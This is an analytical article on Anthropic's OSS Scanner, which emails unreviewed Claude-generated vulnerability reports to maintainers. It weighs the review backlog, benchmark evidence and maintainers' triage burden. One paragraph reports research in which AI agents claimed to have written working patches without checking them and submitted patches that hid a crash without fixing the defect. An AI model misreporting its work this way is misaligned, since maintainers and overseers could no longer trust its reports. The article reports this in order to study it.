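# Anthropic's OSS Scanner and its unreviewed AI vulnerability reports to open-source maintainers

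## How OSS Scanner works and what human review normally adds

OSS Scanner is a free service in which the AI company Anthropic uses its Claude language models to search open-source software for security flaws. Projects must sign up, and their maintainers then receive the models' findings by email without prior human review. Anthropic (2026) launched the service on 8 October 2026 as the open-source part of its Cyber Mission, a wider programme that also offers models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

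Anthropic still uses an older process for reporting flaws, in which outside security experts check a finding first. Comparing it with OSS Scanner shows what the human check does and who has to do that work when Anthropic leaves it out.

### Maintainers, vulnerabilities and disclosure

Anyone may read, reuse and change open-source software, and most other software depends on some of it. Maintainers look after an open-source project and decide what goes into its code. The maintainers who handle security reports are mostly unpaid volunteers, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that gives grants for open-source security.

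A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading other people's data or running commands on their machines. Whether a bug qualifies depends on the project's threat model, which states the attacks the project defends against. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a damaged file. If it opens files from strangers, as a mail server does, anyone can crash it remotely, and most projects would call that a vulnerability. If it only opens a settings file that its own user wrote, the same crash is a nuisance. Two people can therefore agree about what the code does and still disagree about whether the bug is a vulnerability.

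Somebody who finds a vulnerability usually tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details, because attackers read public reports too. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, such a report goes to a tab that outsiders cannot see.

The maintainers then triage the report by working out whether the flaw is real, whether they already know about it, and how much harm it could do. They usually rate the harm as low, medium, high or critical severity. A reproducer, which is a file or small program that triggers the flaw, makes triage easier because it lets others see the flaw happen. If they confirm the report, the maintainers write and release a fix, and may publish an advisory with a public identifier. This can be a CVE number from the CVE programme, a GHSA number from GitHub's advisory database,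 or both. Alpha-Omega cites a count of 88,601 CVE records from the start of 2026 to 29 October, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025.

### The reviewed route

Anthropic was searching open-source code well before October, partly through Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used Claude to hunt for vulnerabilities. It keeps a public dashboard of the results, where Anthropic also describes how a finding gets from the model to the maintainer. In outline:

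1. A Claude model flags a possible flaw and gives it a severity. At this point the finding is a candidate. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* has a broad definition, under which any "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" counts. The model may have made the program fail, or it may only have inferred from the code that the program could fail.
2. Anthropic passes the candidate to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether the bug is real and, if so, how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Critical and high-severity flaws have priority.
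3. The maintainers receive the report in private. In deciding when to approach a project, Anthropic considers how severe the finding is and how many reports the maintainers already have on their hands.
4. The maintainers do their own triage, fix the flaw if they agree that it needs fixing, and choose whether to publish an advisory.
5. Anthropic publishes the details once the time allowed for a fix has run out.

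Anthropic also posts a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which is a short code computed from the document describing the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are published, anyone can recompute it and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them since posting it. The document can include severity ratings from both Claude and the firm, so outsiders can eventually compare them.

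Most of what human review adds comes in step 2. Someone who did not produce the finding tries to trigger the bug, and on this route the firms write reports only for bugs they confirm. The firm also reassesses the severity, which busy maintainers use to sort reports. Review also reduces the number of reports. Because the worst flaws go first, maintainers see fewer trivial ones, and Anthropic can limit what it sends to a project that already has too much to read.

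Checking AI findings before sending them can greatly reduce the number of reports maintainers receive. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is about 16 reports per project, instead of several hundred. The drop doesn't show how often the models were wrong, since the process would presumably also remove duplicates and trivial bugs.

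Even a reviewed report can describe a bug that the project does not regard as a vulnerability, because the maintainers make that decision. Anthropic publishes a "true positive rate", the share of checked findings that the reviewing firms confirmed as real. The rate includes duplicates, as well as bugs outside the project's threat model or in hard-to-reach code, which maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic says that it learns of a maintainer's refusal only after the maintainer has read the report, and that a firm may sometimes get a verdict wrong.

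### Signing up

Projects have to ask to join OSS Scanner. Anthropic's overview and FAQ, *OSS Scanner*, describes the service as an "optional fast track" for projects that want reports without human review.

One of the project's core maintainers applies by opening a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or decline, in Anthropic's GitHub repository. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, a German-language article from two days after the launch, writes that the applicant has to supply the address of the project's code, a contact address, and a Dockerfile. The addresses go into a short configuration file. The Dockerfile is a script that builds a container, a self-contained environment holding the project and all the other software it depends on. The container has to be complete because the scan runs without internet access, so the models cannot download a missing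 library. A working build also lets the models run the software as well as read its code, and they need to run it to produce an input that breaks it.

Anthropic manually checks that each applicant is a core maintainer. This is sensible because each bundle of reports lists possible vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed. Anthropic can also remove a project at any time.

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, maintainers can tell the scanner which parts of the code to examine, which inputs an attacker might control, how the project rates severity, and what kind of patch they would find helpful. In effect, the project can supply its threat model in advance. This helps because much of triage consists of applying the threat model to a bug that everyone agrees exists. How much it helps will depend on how clearly the maintainers wrote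 the guidance and how well the AI models follow it.

Anthropic takes its criteria for selecting projects largely from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, which accepts "established projects that have a critical impact on infrastructure and user security". The OSS-Fuzz criteria include, in particular, how exposed a project is to remote attack and how many users and other projects depend on it. Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often its code changes, its licence, its popularity on GitHub, and its "criticality score", a rating of importance from the Open Source Security Foundation. New projects usually don't qualify. Forks, which are copies of a project that other developers have taken in their own direction, usually don't either, unless they are distinct enough to qualify by themselves.

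Anthropic also says the service is intended for projects that can keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are already struggling with the number of reports they get. Two days after the launch, Cornelißen found nine projects in the repository, including Bitcoin Core, the package manager Homebrew and the cryptographic libraries Botan and NSS.

OSS Scanner follows OSS-Fuzz in more than its entry rules. In both services, a large company repeatedly scans enrolled projects on its own machines and tells the maintainers what it finds, but the two search differently. A fuzzer runs a program on many malformed inputs and records the ones that break it, so each finding comes with evidence that something went wrong, though not that an attacker could exploit it. A language model can also find flaws that never cause a crash. Anthropic's wider search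 has found a way to gain administrator rights in Rocket.Chat, a chat server, without logging in, and a way for strangers to read the databases of sites that run the publishing software Ghost. Finding such flaws requires reasoning about what the code is supposed to permit. That reasoning can be wrong in ways that a crash cannot, so a second reader is more useful here than in fuzzing.

### From the scan to the inbox

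Once Anthropic has accepted the pull request, Claude agents search the code. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs as it goes. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic promises thorough, periodic scans by its strongest models, which Cornelißen notes include Claude Mythos. Agents also cross-check the findings, so maintainers don't get quite raw output, but the agents that check the findings may well share blind spots with those that produced them.

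The reports then go straight to maintainers, skipping step 2 of the reviewed route. No outside firm has reproduced the flaw or given it a second severity rating, and the model has written the text itself. The selection that goes with step 2 is also skipped, so maintainers receive minor findings along with serious ones. Anthropic says it skips this step because its reviewers cannot keep pace, having reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by the launch.

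Each report contains a reproducer and an explanation of the flaw. Where possible, it also contains a proposed patch and the result of a bisection, a search back through the project's history for the change that introduced the bug. Knowing that change helps maintainers tell which released versions are at risk.

The reproducer helps most to make up for the missing human review, because maintainers can run it themselves. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which had already received raw model output from Anthropic, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". That seems right for confirming that the software misbehaves, but less clearly so for deciding whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability, since a reproducer can show a real crash that no attacker could cause.

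Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the reports reached curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Max Dymond, a fellow maintainer, opened the pull request at the end of October, and Anthropic enrolled the project swiftly. The maintainers heard nothing more until early on 5 November, when an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. It came with one large archive containing a separate text file for each finding, the reproducers and, in many cases, a suggested patch. The scanner had rated one of the vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low, and it also reported 23 ordinary bugs.

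On the reviewed route, which prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws, few of these reports would have reached curl soon, if ever. Stenberg also paced the reports himself, filing the 45 in curl's own tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team.

Later scans look for flaws in new code and for older flaws that earlier scans missed. Pogorelec reports that how often they run will depend on factors such as demand and how widely people use the project. In mid-November Stenberg knew of no official statement about the exact model or the interval between scans, so maintainers have little information for planning when to set time aside for the next bundle.

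### Leaving, and unreviewed reports before the launch

A project can use another pull request to pause the service by adding a line to its configuration file, or to leave by deleting its folder from the repository. A project that leaves goes back to receiving only what Anthropic sends under its standard process, which has continued since the launch. Anthropic may later validate a finding that it first sent unreviewed, and its usual 90-day deadline for publication can start only then.

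Unreviewed reports predate OSS Scanner. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that some open-source organisations asked Anthropic for everything its models had found in their software, including findings nobody had reviewed, and that these requests prompted the company to create the service. Cornelißen cites Anthropic's own figure of just under 5,000 reports that maintainers obtained by asking.

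The dashboard has a lower number. On 2 November it showed 5,087 findings reported to maintainers across Anthropic's whole disclosure programme. Of these, 1,862 had gone through the outside firms and 3,225, nearly two thirds, had gone directly to maintainers. The 3,225 can't be treated as OSS Scanner's output, because Anthropic gives maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons for direct disclosure and its headline counts don't list OSS Scanner separately. Anthropic had also just lowered the count of direct reports, along with two other totals, after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another, which may explain part of the gap.

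## Anthropic's reasons for skipping human review

Anthropic says it sends unreviewed reports because its models find flaws much faster than people can check them. While a finding waits for a check, the flaw stays in the software and attackers may find it too. Model-written reports used to be mostly useless, but Anthropic thinks the current ones are good enough to send as they are. It also notes that maintainers only get them if they sign up.

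The case for skipping human review depends mostly on the quality of the reports. A long queue is a reason to act, but it wouldn't justify emailing volunteers thousands of bad reports, even if they had asked to receive reports.

### The backlog

Anthropic describes the problem most fully in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. The slow part of software security used to be finding vulnerabilities, the company wrote, and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Reviewers have to verify each flaw and check whether a fix already exists, while the models continue to flag candidates.

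Anthropic's dashboard shows how far the reviewers have fallen behind. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 29,439 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,123 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed | 21,119 | 23,316 | 31,590 |

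Between the October and November updates, the models added 8,527 candidates and the firms reviewed 253, or about one for every 34 added. At that rate, the firms would need more than ten years to review the remaining 31,590. They averaged a faster pace from 22 May to 2 November, when they reviewed 4,476 candidates, or roughly 830 a month, which would let them finish in a little over three years. Both estimates assume that the models find nothing new in the meantime. If the models kept adding candidates at October's rate, the firms would have to work about ten times faster than their average since May just to stop the backlog from growing.

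These estimates are very rough, partly because October looks unusual. Between 22 May and 2 October, the models found 6,420 new candidates and the firms reviewed 4,223, or about two for every three found. In October, the monthly number of reviews fell by about three quarters, while the number of new candidates rose almost sixfold. Anthropic launched OSS Scanner that month, and if the counts include its findings, part of the increase came from findings that Anthropic never planned to have reviewed.

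There is also less work left than the number of candidates would suggest. Some are duplicates or mistaken guesses, and Anthropic has already sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, so those are no longer waiting for review in the same sense.

The ten-year queue is also less urgent than its size suggests, because Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did much of this searching, rated most of the findings medium or low. In May, it rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those, which left 4,450. The firms have done 4,476 reviews since then, just about enough to clear those 4,450 if they had reviewed nothing else, although new high and critical candidates kept arriving.

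Validation isn't the only thing delaying reports. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that the project is unlikely to fix, and Anthropic may have sent others directly. Anthropic says it is still holding many confirmed bugs because of "capacity limitations", and skipping validation doesn't speed up those reports because they have already been validated.

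Part of the capacity shortage is among maintainers. Anthropic wrote in May that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic is right that its reviewers can't keep up with the backlog. This supports sending unreviewed reports to projects with time to spare. But Anthropic controls how fast the backlog grows, so it equally supports scanning fewer projects, hiring more reviewers, or sending fewer reports and checking each more thoroughly, as in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe. Cornelißen similarly argues that the service solves a problem of Anthropic's own, and that whether it also solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have.

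### What waiting costs

A serious flaw can do great damage if attackers find it first. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The project has since patched the flaw. Leaving a finding like that in a queue for three years would give attackers more time to discover it themselves.

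Because Anthropic keeps unreported findings secret, the risk of waiting depends, for most flaws, on how likely someone else is to find the same one. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI agents found while working on other tasks, and these had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Those flaws survived when searching took a lot of effort, which Anthropic says is no longer true, so their age is weak evidence that waiting a few more months is safe now. In May the company expected models with skills similar to Mythos Preview's to be widely available soon.

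There is some evidence that different models find the same flaws. Wang and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each search the latest code of 431 open-source projects separately. GPT-4.1, the weaker model, found seven new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 found 22, including four of those seven. These numbers are small, but Stenberg, who receives such reports, has the same impression. He thinks that if curl hadn't asked for its 45 reports, other people with capable models would probably have found the flaws and reported them separately.

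If other people would find the flaws anyway, attackers might be among them, which strengthens Anthropic's case for reporting quickly. But it also weakens the case, because some of the flaws would then have reached the maintainers without OSS Scanner, perhaps one at a time, which is easier to deal with than a bundle of 45.

Anthropic has also published a selection of supporting statements from maintainers. One, from Noah Misch of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, concerns fixing flaws before a general release. This argument is about timing, which matters for a project like PostgreSQL. The dashboard lists a high-severity PostgreSQL flaw that lets someone who hasn't logged in send a server process into endless recursion.

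However, a reported flaw remains open until maintainers write a fix and users install it, and maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings reported by 2 November. Reporting a flaw months earlier helps when maintainers have time to act on it and the flaw is serious enough for the delay to matter. The delay matters little for low-severity flaws, and the scanner rated 44 of the 45 flaws it found in curl as low-severity.

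### Whether the reports are good enough

Few people dispute that AI reports have improved. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who calls the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but says Anthropic's, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". His comparison is directly relevant to OSS Scanner because he has read unreviewed reports, and OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, has plenty of experience with reports from people.

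The statement also describes only one project's experience, and Anthropic chose it. The company would presumably not have quoted a maintainer who found the raw reports tiresome.

Others have also noticed AI vulnerability reports improving. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering out false AI findings, reports that curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, after AI submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI bug reports in open-source projects, cites the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who saw low-quality AI submissions give way to "real reports". According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. But Mozilla was searching its own code,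 which put it in a stronger position than a volunteer who gets an email from Anthropic.

Anthropic's launch post cites results on CyberGym, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built. It says that language models went from finding under 20% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, though "finding" overstates what the models do.

CyberGym consists of 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects and the maintainers have since fixed. In the main task, which is presumably the one behind Anthropic's figures, the model gets the code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw. The description has a median length of 24 words and covers things like the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The model then has to reproduce the flaw by writing an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The task is much harder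 without the description. In 2025 GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the cases with it and 3.5% without.

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, tested something closer to what OSS Scanner does. Their agents got the code of a project with a known vulnerability, but no description, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch. They had 90 minutes and 10 dollars' worth of computing for each of 920 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best:

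- It triggered a crash in 67.9% of cases.
- In 65.9% it also wrote a patch that stopped its own crash and passed the project's tests.
- In 22.2% the patch also stopped the crash from the vulnerability that the case was built around.

The last figure looks worse than it is, because the model had usually found and fixed a different crash, which may have been just as real. Still, a model can search a project successfully and miss a known flaw. OSS Scanner uses stronger models, so its results are probably better.

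Neither benchmark shows how many of the reports in a bundle will be wrong. Every case contains a real vulnerability, and the researchers count only successes, so false alarms don't lower a model's score, though in practice maintainers would receive them. Both benchmarks also cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs, which testing tools can detect automatically. They leave out faulty permission checks and other logic errors, which a crash can't confirm. Neither benchmark requires anyone to judge how severe a bug is or whether it falls within the project's threat model.

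Wang and colleagues' search of current code is more informative here than their benchmark results. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which people reviewed by hand to confirm 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. The same review reduced GPT-4.1's 16 crashes to seven vulnerabilities. Even though every finding came with a working crash, people cut the list by more than half. With OSS Scanner, maintainers have to do whatever part of this review the checking agents don't.

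It is uncertain how much the agents can do. The paper *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. The flaw was supposed to let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacted to malformed ones, but a single practical test disproved it. This makes the reproducers in OSS Scanner's reports more valuable, since running one is this kind of test. But the *Copilot or Culprit?* study found that maintainers reject 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, against 5.14% of others. The study covers AI tools in general, and Anthropic's reproducers may well be better than average.

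Agents can also overstate what they have done. In failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, Shi and colleagues found agents that claimed to have written a working patch without checking it. A small share of the patches that passed every test only added a guard where the program crashed and left the underlying defect in place. The paper recommends treating such patches as candidates for further review, which seems like good advice for OSS Scanner's patches too.

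The share of false alarms among all the models' unfiltered findings is still missing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls the published successes of Mythos a "highlight reel" without it. Anthropic has since tested an early version of the scanner on 97 findings rated high or critical, and the testers judged only one invalid. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it leaves out the medium and low findings that make up most of a bundle like curl's.

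Anthropic says that it "can't guarantee the scanner will be perfect" and that reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. It also warns on the dashboard that the findings it sends directly may contain false positives. The evidence makes it likely that a typical report identifies a real flaw in the code. There is much weaker evidence that the flaw is a vulnerability, which maintainers also need to know when deciding what to do first.

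### Maintainers who want raw reports

Some maintainers want everything the models find. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports at maintainers' request, 175 of them for flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. By the October launch, Anthropic put the total at just under 5,000. The dashboard's count is lower, though still nearly three times the May number, and it isn't limited to requested reports.

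These are counts of reports, however, and one project that asks for everything can account for many of them. The number of projects that asked would be a better measure of demand. The numbering in OSS Scanner's repository gives a hint of it. Stenberg says curl's request, at the end of October, was number 1191. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in one sequence, so that figure includes Anthropic's own changes and probably many unsuitable applicants. It still suggests considerable interest in a service that was three weeks old.

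Maintainers consent to receive the unreviewed AI reports, so the most obvious complaint, that nobody asked for them, does not apply. Their consent also means the reports can meet a lower standard of quality than unsolicited ones would have to. A well-staffed project might reasonably accept ten minor reports to get one serious one, and it knows better than Anthropic whether that is worthwhile.

Fairly few projects can make this trade, since Anthropic intends the service for those already keeping up with verified serious reports. In the service's FAQ, Anthropic says there is "little downside to signing up" for eligible projects, but the downside is obvious for the many projects that are already overwhelmed. In its May update, Anthropic gave the large number of poor AI reports as a reason to take "considerable care" before sending anything, and in the FAQ it still credits human review with protecting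 projects from false positives.

Maintainers also have to decide whether to take part before the first bundle arrives, when they don't yet know how many reports will come or how serious the flaws will be. Stenberg writes that curl joined willingly because reports of flaws and bugs help the project improve. After going through the first 45 reports, he thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

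## The objection that checking is shifted to maintainers

The main objection to OSS Scanner is that its findings still need checking and Anthropic has given that job to maintainers. The news site Implicator raised it on 9 October, the day after the launch, and reported that nobody had published an independent audit of the scanner. The people who tested 97 of the findings already review reports for Anthropic, so without an audit, projects have little outside evidence that would let them accept the rest unchecked.

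A day later, Cornelißen argued in more detail that Anthropic still has a bottleneck and is passing the checking to the same people who have to write the fixes. On this account, volunteers end up doing quality control on a model whose own maker can't keep up with its output. The service's terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything, and cap Anthropic's total liability at 1,000 dollars. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability just as broadly, but the cap still leaves the project to bear any losses above that amount from a bad patch.

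Only part of the checking shifts to maintainers, because they also triage reviewed reports and would have had to read and confirm the serious ones anyway. The extra work comes from reports that the outside firms would have rejected, merged or put at the back of the queue. By 2 November the firms had confirmed about 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent maintainers fewer than a third of the confirmed ones through the reviewed route. Some of the rest are only waiting to be sent. Still, the reviewed route seems to spare maintainers more work by holding back duplicates and minor bugs than by catching false alarms.

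The security firm VulnCheck has similarly accused Anthropic's wider programme of overwhelming maintainers with findings of little value. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared this complaint with Anthropic's dashboard and accepted only part of it. One reason for caution is that VulnCheck starts from the full count of candidate findings, most of which had not reached any maintainer.

### Who should pay for the checking

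The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Triage takes time from people who know a project's code well, and there are few of them.
2. A company with a strong model can produce reports at very little cost to itself.
3. Anyone who can cheaply create work for other people should bear the cost of that work, or at least keep it down.
4. So Anthropic should pay for the checking before it sends anything.

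Triage certainly takes a lot of time, though estimates vary. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, used to need 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, according to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from two days before the launch, estimates hours to days per issue. Even at ImageMagick's pace, a bundle of 45 reports like curl's would take 22 to 45 hours. Stenberg adds that better reports take more time, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. If so, the improved quality that Anthropic cites as a reason for sending raw reports has also made each report more work to triage.

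Reports have meanwhile become cheap to produce. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says of AI-written contributions of all kinds that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." *Bugonomics* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that finding vulnerabilities now costs almost nothing, while fixing them still costs a good deal. In the CyberGym-E2E tests, $10 of computing was usually enough for the best model to trigger a crash. Anthropic's scans may well cost more, but the company can buy more computing much faster than a project can train another maintainer.

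The claim that whoever creates the work should bear the burden of it is easier to dispute. Maintainers have traditionally seen a vulnerability report as a favour. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls teaching this to new members of the Go programming language's security team. Researchers offered insight and confidentiality, and the team owed them a prompt answer and credit in return. A report of a serious flaw is worth far more than the hours it takes to read, and it would be odd to say the finder also owes the maintainers for those hours.

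The claim is much more convincing for minor findings, where reading the report may take more effort than the fix is worth. So a lot depends on what a typical bundle contains, and curl's first bundle, with almost nothing above low severity, supports the critics.

Existing guidance for people who scan other people's code also puts much of the checking on the finder. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, recommends giving the scanner the project's current threat model, testing a proposed fix, and confirming that an exploit demonstrates a vulnerability and not merely a bug. Anthropic could fairly say that OSS Scanner does most of this automatically, but it is doubtful that the scanner can reliably confirm that an exploit shows a vulnerability. Stenberg's slides describe AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak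 at understanding security context", and a human reviewer would be most useful for that part of triage.

However, an outside reviewer may not be much better at checking reports. In a July post on the oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), one participant wrote that the bugs in AI reports are now real but mostly not practical vulnerabilities, and that the people with the skill to assess them in private are already embedded in the projects and busy with other things. In the participant's view, the projects need more contributors, and an outside consultant telling them what to fix is little help. Valsorda similarly thinks that outsiders can't contribute much to triage unless the maintainers already trust them.

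This seems right about threat models, which maintainers know best. But triage also includes running the reproducer, merging duplicates and putting the worst findings first, and Anthropic could pay a competent outsider to do all of that. The critics' conclusion therefore holds only for the final judgement, which maintainers would still have to make themselves.

How much time the sorting would save depends on where a project's time goes, and maintainers disagree about that. 商傳媒 quotes a maintainer of Netty, a Java library for network programs, as saying that fixing is now the hard part and depends entirely on how much time the maintainers have. Stenberg says in his slides that fixes are usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. Each may be right about their own code. Human review before reports arrive would help a project like curl a lot, but Netty and similar projects would gain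 more from a good patch, which OSS Scanner at least tries to supply.

### The reply that maintainers agreed to it

Enrolment is voluntary, so Anthropic is not imposing work on maintainers, as Cornelißen concedes. According to the article, a project with its own security team can also quickly check a finding that comes with a working exploit.

Maintainers can easily decline to enrol, but once they have consented, it is harder to ignore a bundle that arrives. Valsorda writes that ignoring a security report has traditionally been a sign to users that a project doesn't care about their safety, and calls it "rightly a reason for shame", but thinks this duty may be ending now that anyone can get the same results from a model. Until other maintainers agree, joining OSS Scanner means accepting an unknown amount of work that they can't decently put off. A single core maintainer can apply for the whole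 project, so the person who signs up may not be the one who does the work.

Maintainers' consent also doesn't show that the offer is a good one. A maintainer choosing between unreviewed reports now and reviewed reports at some unknown date may sensibly take the unreviewed ones, but might have preferred reports that someone had sorted first, which Anthropic doesn't offer. Sign-ups can show that maintainers prefer OSS Scanner to waiting, but not that they prefer it to a version with some human checking.

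Anthropic's defenders can also cite Stenberg's view that other people would have reported curl's flaws anyway. Consistent with this, his slides attribute duplicate reports to several people running the same tools. If he is right, OSS Scanner created less new work than it appears to have. An early bundle might even save work, because maintainers can close later copies by pointing to a report they have already handled.

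This is a good argument for wanting the reports, but it doesn't settle who should check them. The alternative it assumes is a future in which strangers send the same findings unchecked, whereas the critics' alternative is that Anthropic checks them before sending. Triaging a flaw takes the same time whether or not ten other people could find it. The threat from attackers, which makes speed important, may also be smaller than the number of findings implies. Valsorda expects attackers to have the same trouble as defenders telling which findings are real, so a long unsorted list is of limited use to them too.

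### Projects without spare time

Cornelißen's other complaint is that OSS Scanner helps the projects that need it least. The service is for projects that can already handle serious reports, and Cornelißen gives PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl as examples. A library that many other projects depend on, but that two people maintain in the evenings, has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time to review its findings.

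That describes the eligibility rules fairly, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should relax them. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. For the less popular project, a bundle of 45 reports would be nearly four years' worth. Sending it unsorted to two volunteers would probably do more harm than leaving them out.

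The standard process continues for everyone else, and its selection and slower pace suit small projects better. In principle, OSS Scanner should speed it up, because each finding that goes straight to OpenSSL is one the outside firms don't have to review, which leaves them more time for the two-person library. There is no sign of this so far, since the firms' reviews slowed sharply in the month of the launch. That is only one month, and nothing shows that the launch caused the slowdown. But if reviews stay at that level, the reviewed route will be a weak answer to the objection, because most small projects would wait years for anything but the most serious findings.

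The rules are also a poor guide to which projects have time to check reports. Anthropic selects projects mainly by things it can measure from outside, such as age and popularity, and none of these shows how many people answer the security mailbox. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software, and that Express, a very widely used JavaScript framework for building websites, publicly joined a three-week pause in security work this autumn. A project like Express could meet every published measure of importance and still have nobody free to read a bundle. Anthropic lets the maintainers judge whether they can keep up.

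Overstretched projects lack people, and some companies have tried to supply them. In June the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, which pairs the firm's engineers with maintainers to sift AI findings and fix the real ones. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), dozens of engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects. This comes much closer than OSS Scanner to what the critics want, because the engineers do some of the maintainers' work. But it needs dozens of engineers, and few companies could keep that up for thousands of projects.

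### Systems that check first

The critics' best evidence is that others use the same kind of model and check its findings before sending them. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe uses MDASH, a Microsoft tool in which teams of AI agents look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, explains. 商傳媒 describes how the pilot filtered the findings:

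- Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned each project.
- GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, removed duplicate reports.
- Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix.
- The maintainers received only what was left, in private.

Wolf and Cochran give the raw total of findings only as "thousands". If that means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% became reports. Zorz (2026) writes in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that GitHub Security Lab follows a similar rule in its own AI audits, where a researcher checks every report.

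The manual checking took about two days per project on average, or 12 days for all six. That is about an hour for each of the 99 reports if one researcher handled each project, or closer to seven hours if all seven researchers spent both days on every project. At the same rate, checking 100 projects once would take roughly one to seven people working for a year. Anthropic could surely afford that, although repeated scans would cost more.

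The MDASH pilot's results are encouraging, but it is too early to say that checked reports get fixes to users faster. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, but only 14 of those fixes had appeared in a release. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have "created and released fixes". By that measure, the pilot's rate was about 14%, close to the roughly 12% that Anthropic's programme had reached by 2 November. The MDASH reports may well be newer, in which case more releases will follow.

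MDASH also doesn't address the complaint about neglected projects. All six projects, including Express, Netty and ImageMagick, were already receiving money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. A company choosing where to send its researchers is likely to start with well-known software, as Anthropic did.

Scrutineer, an open-source tool that its developer built for Alpha-Omega, relies more on automatic filtering. It first works out the project's threat model, using whatever the maintainers have written about which bugs count, and marks each part as documented or inferred. An AI model then lists every place where the code does something dangerous, such as running a command or opening a file, without assessing any of them. After that, it tries to trace each place back to input that an attacker could control, and drops the finding if it can't.

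Scrutineer uses a lightweight classifier to sort findings rated high or critical into true, false, already fixed and uncertain, then separately verifies those marked true. It can also draft a patch and check whether the patch would break other software that depends on the project.

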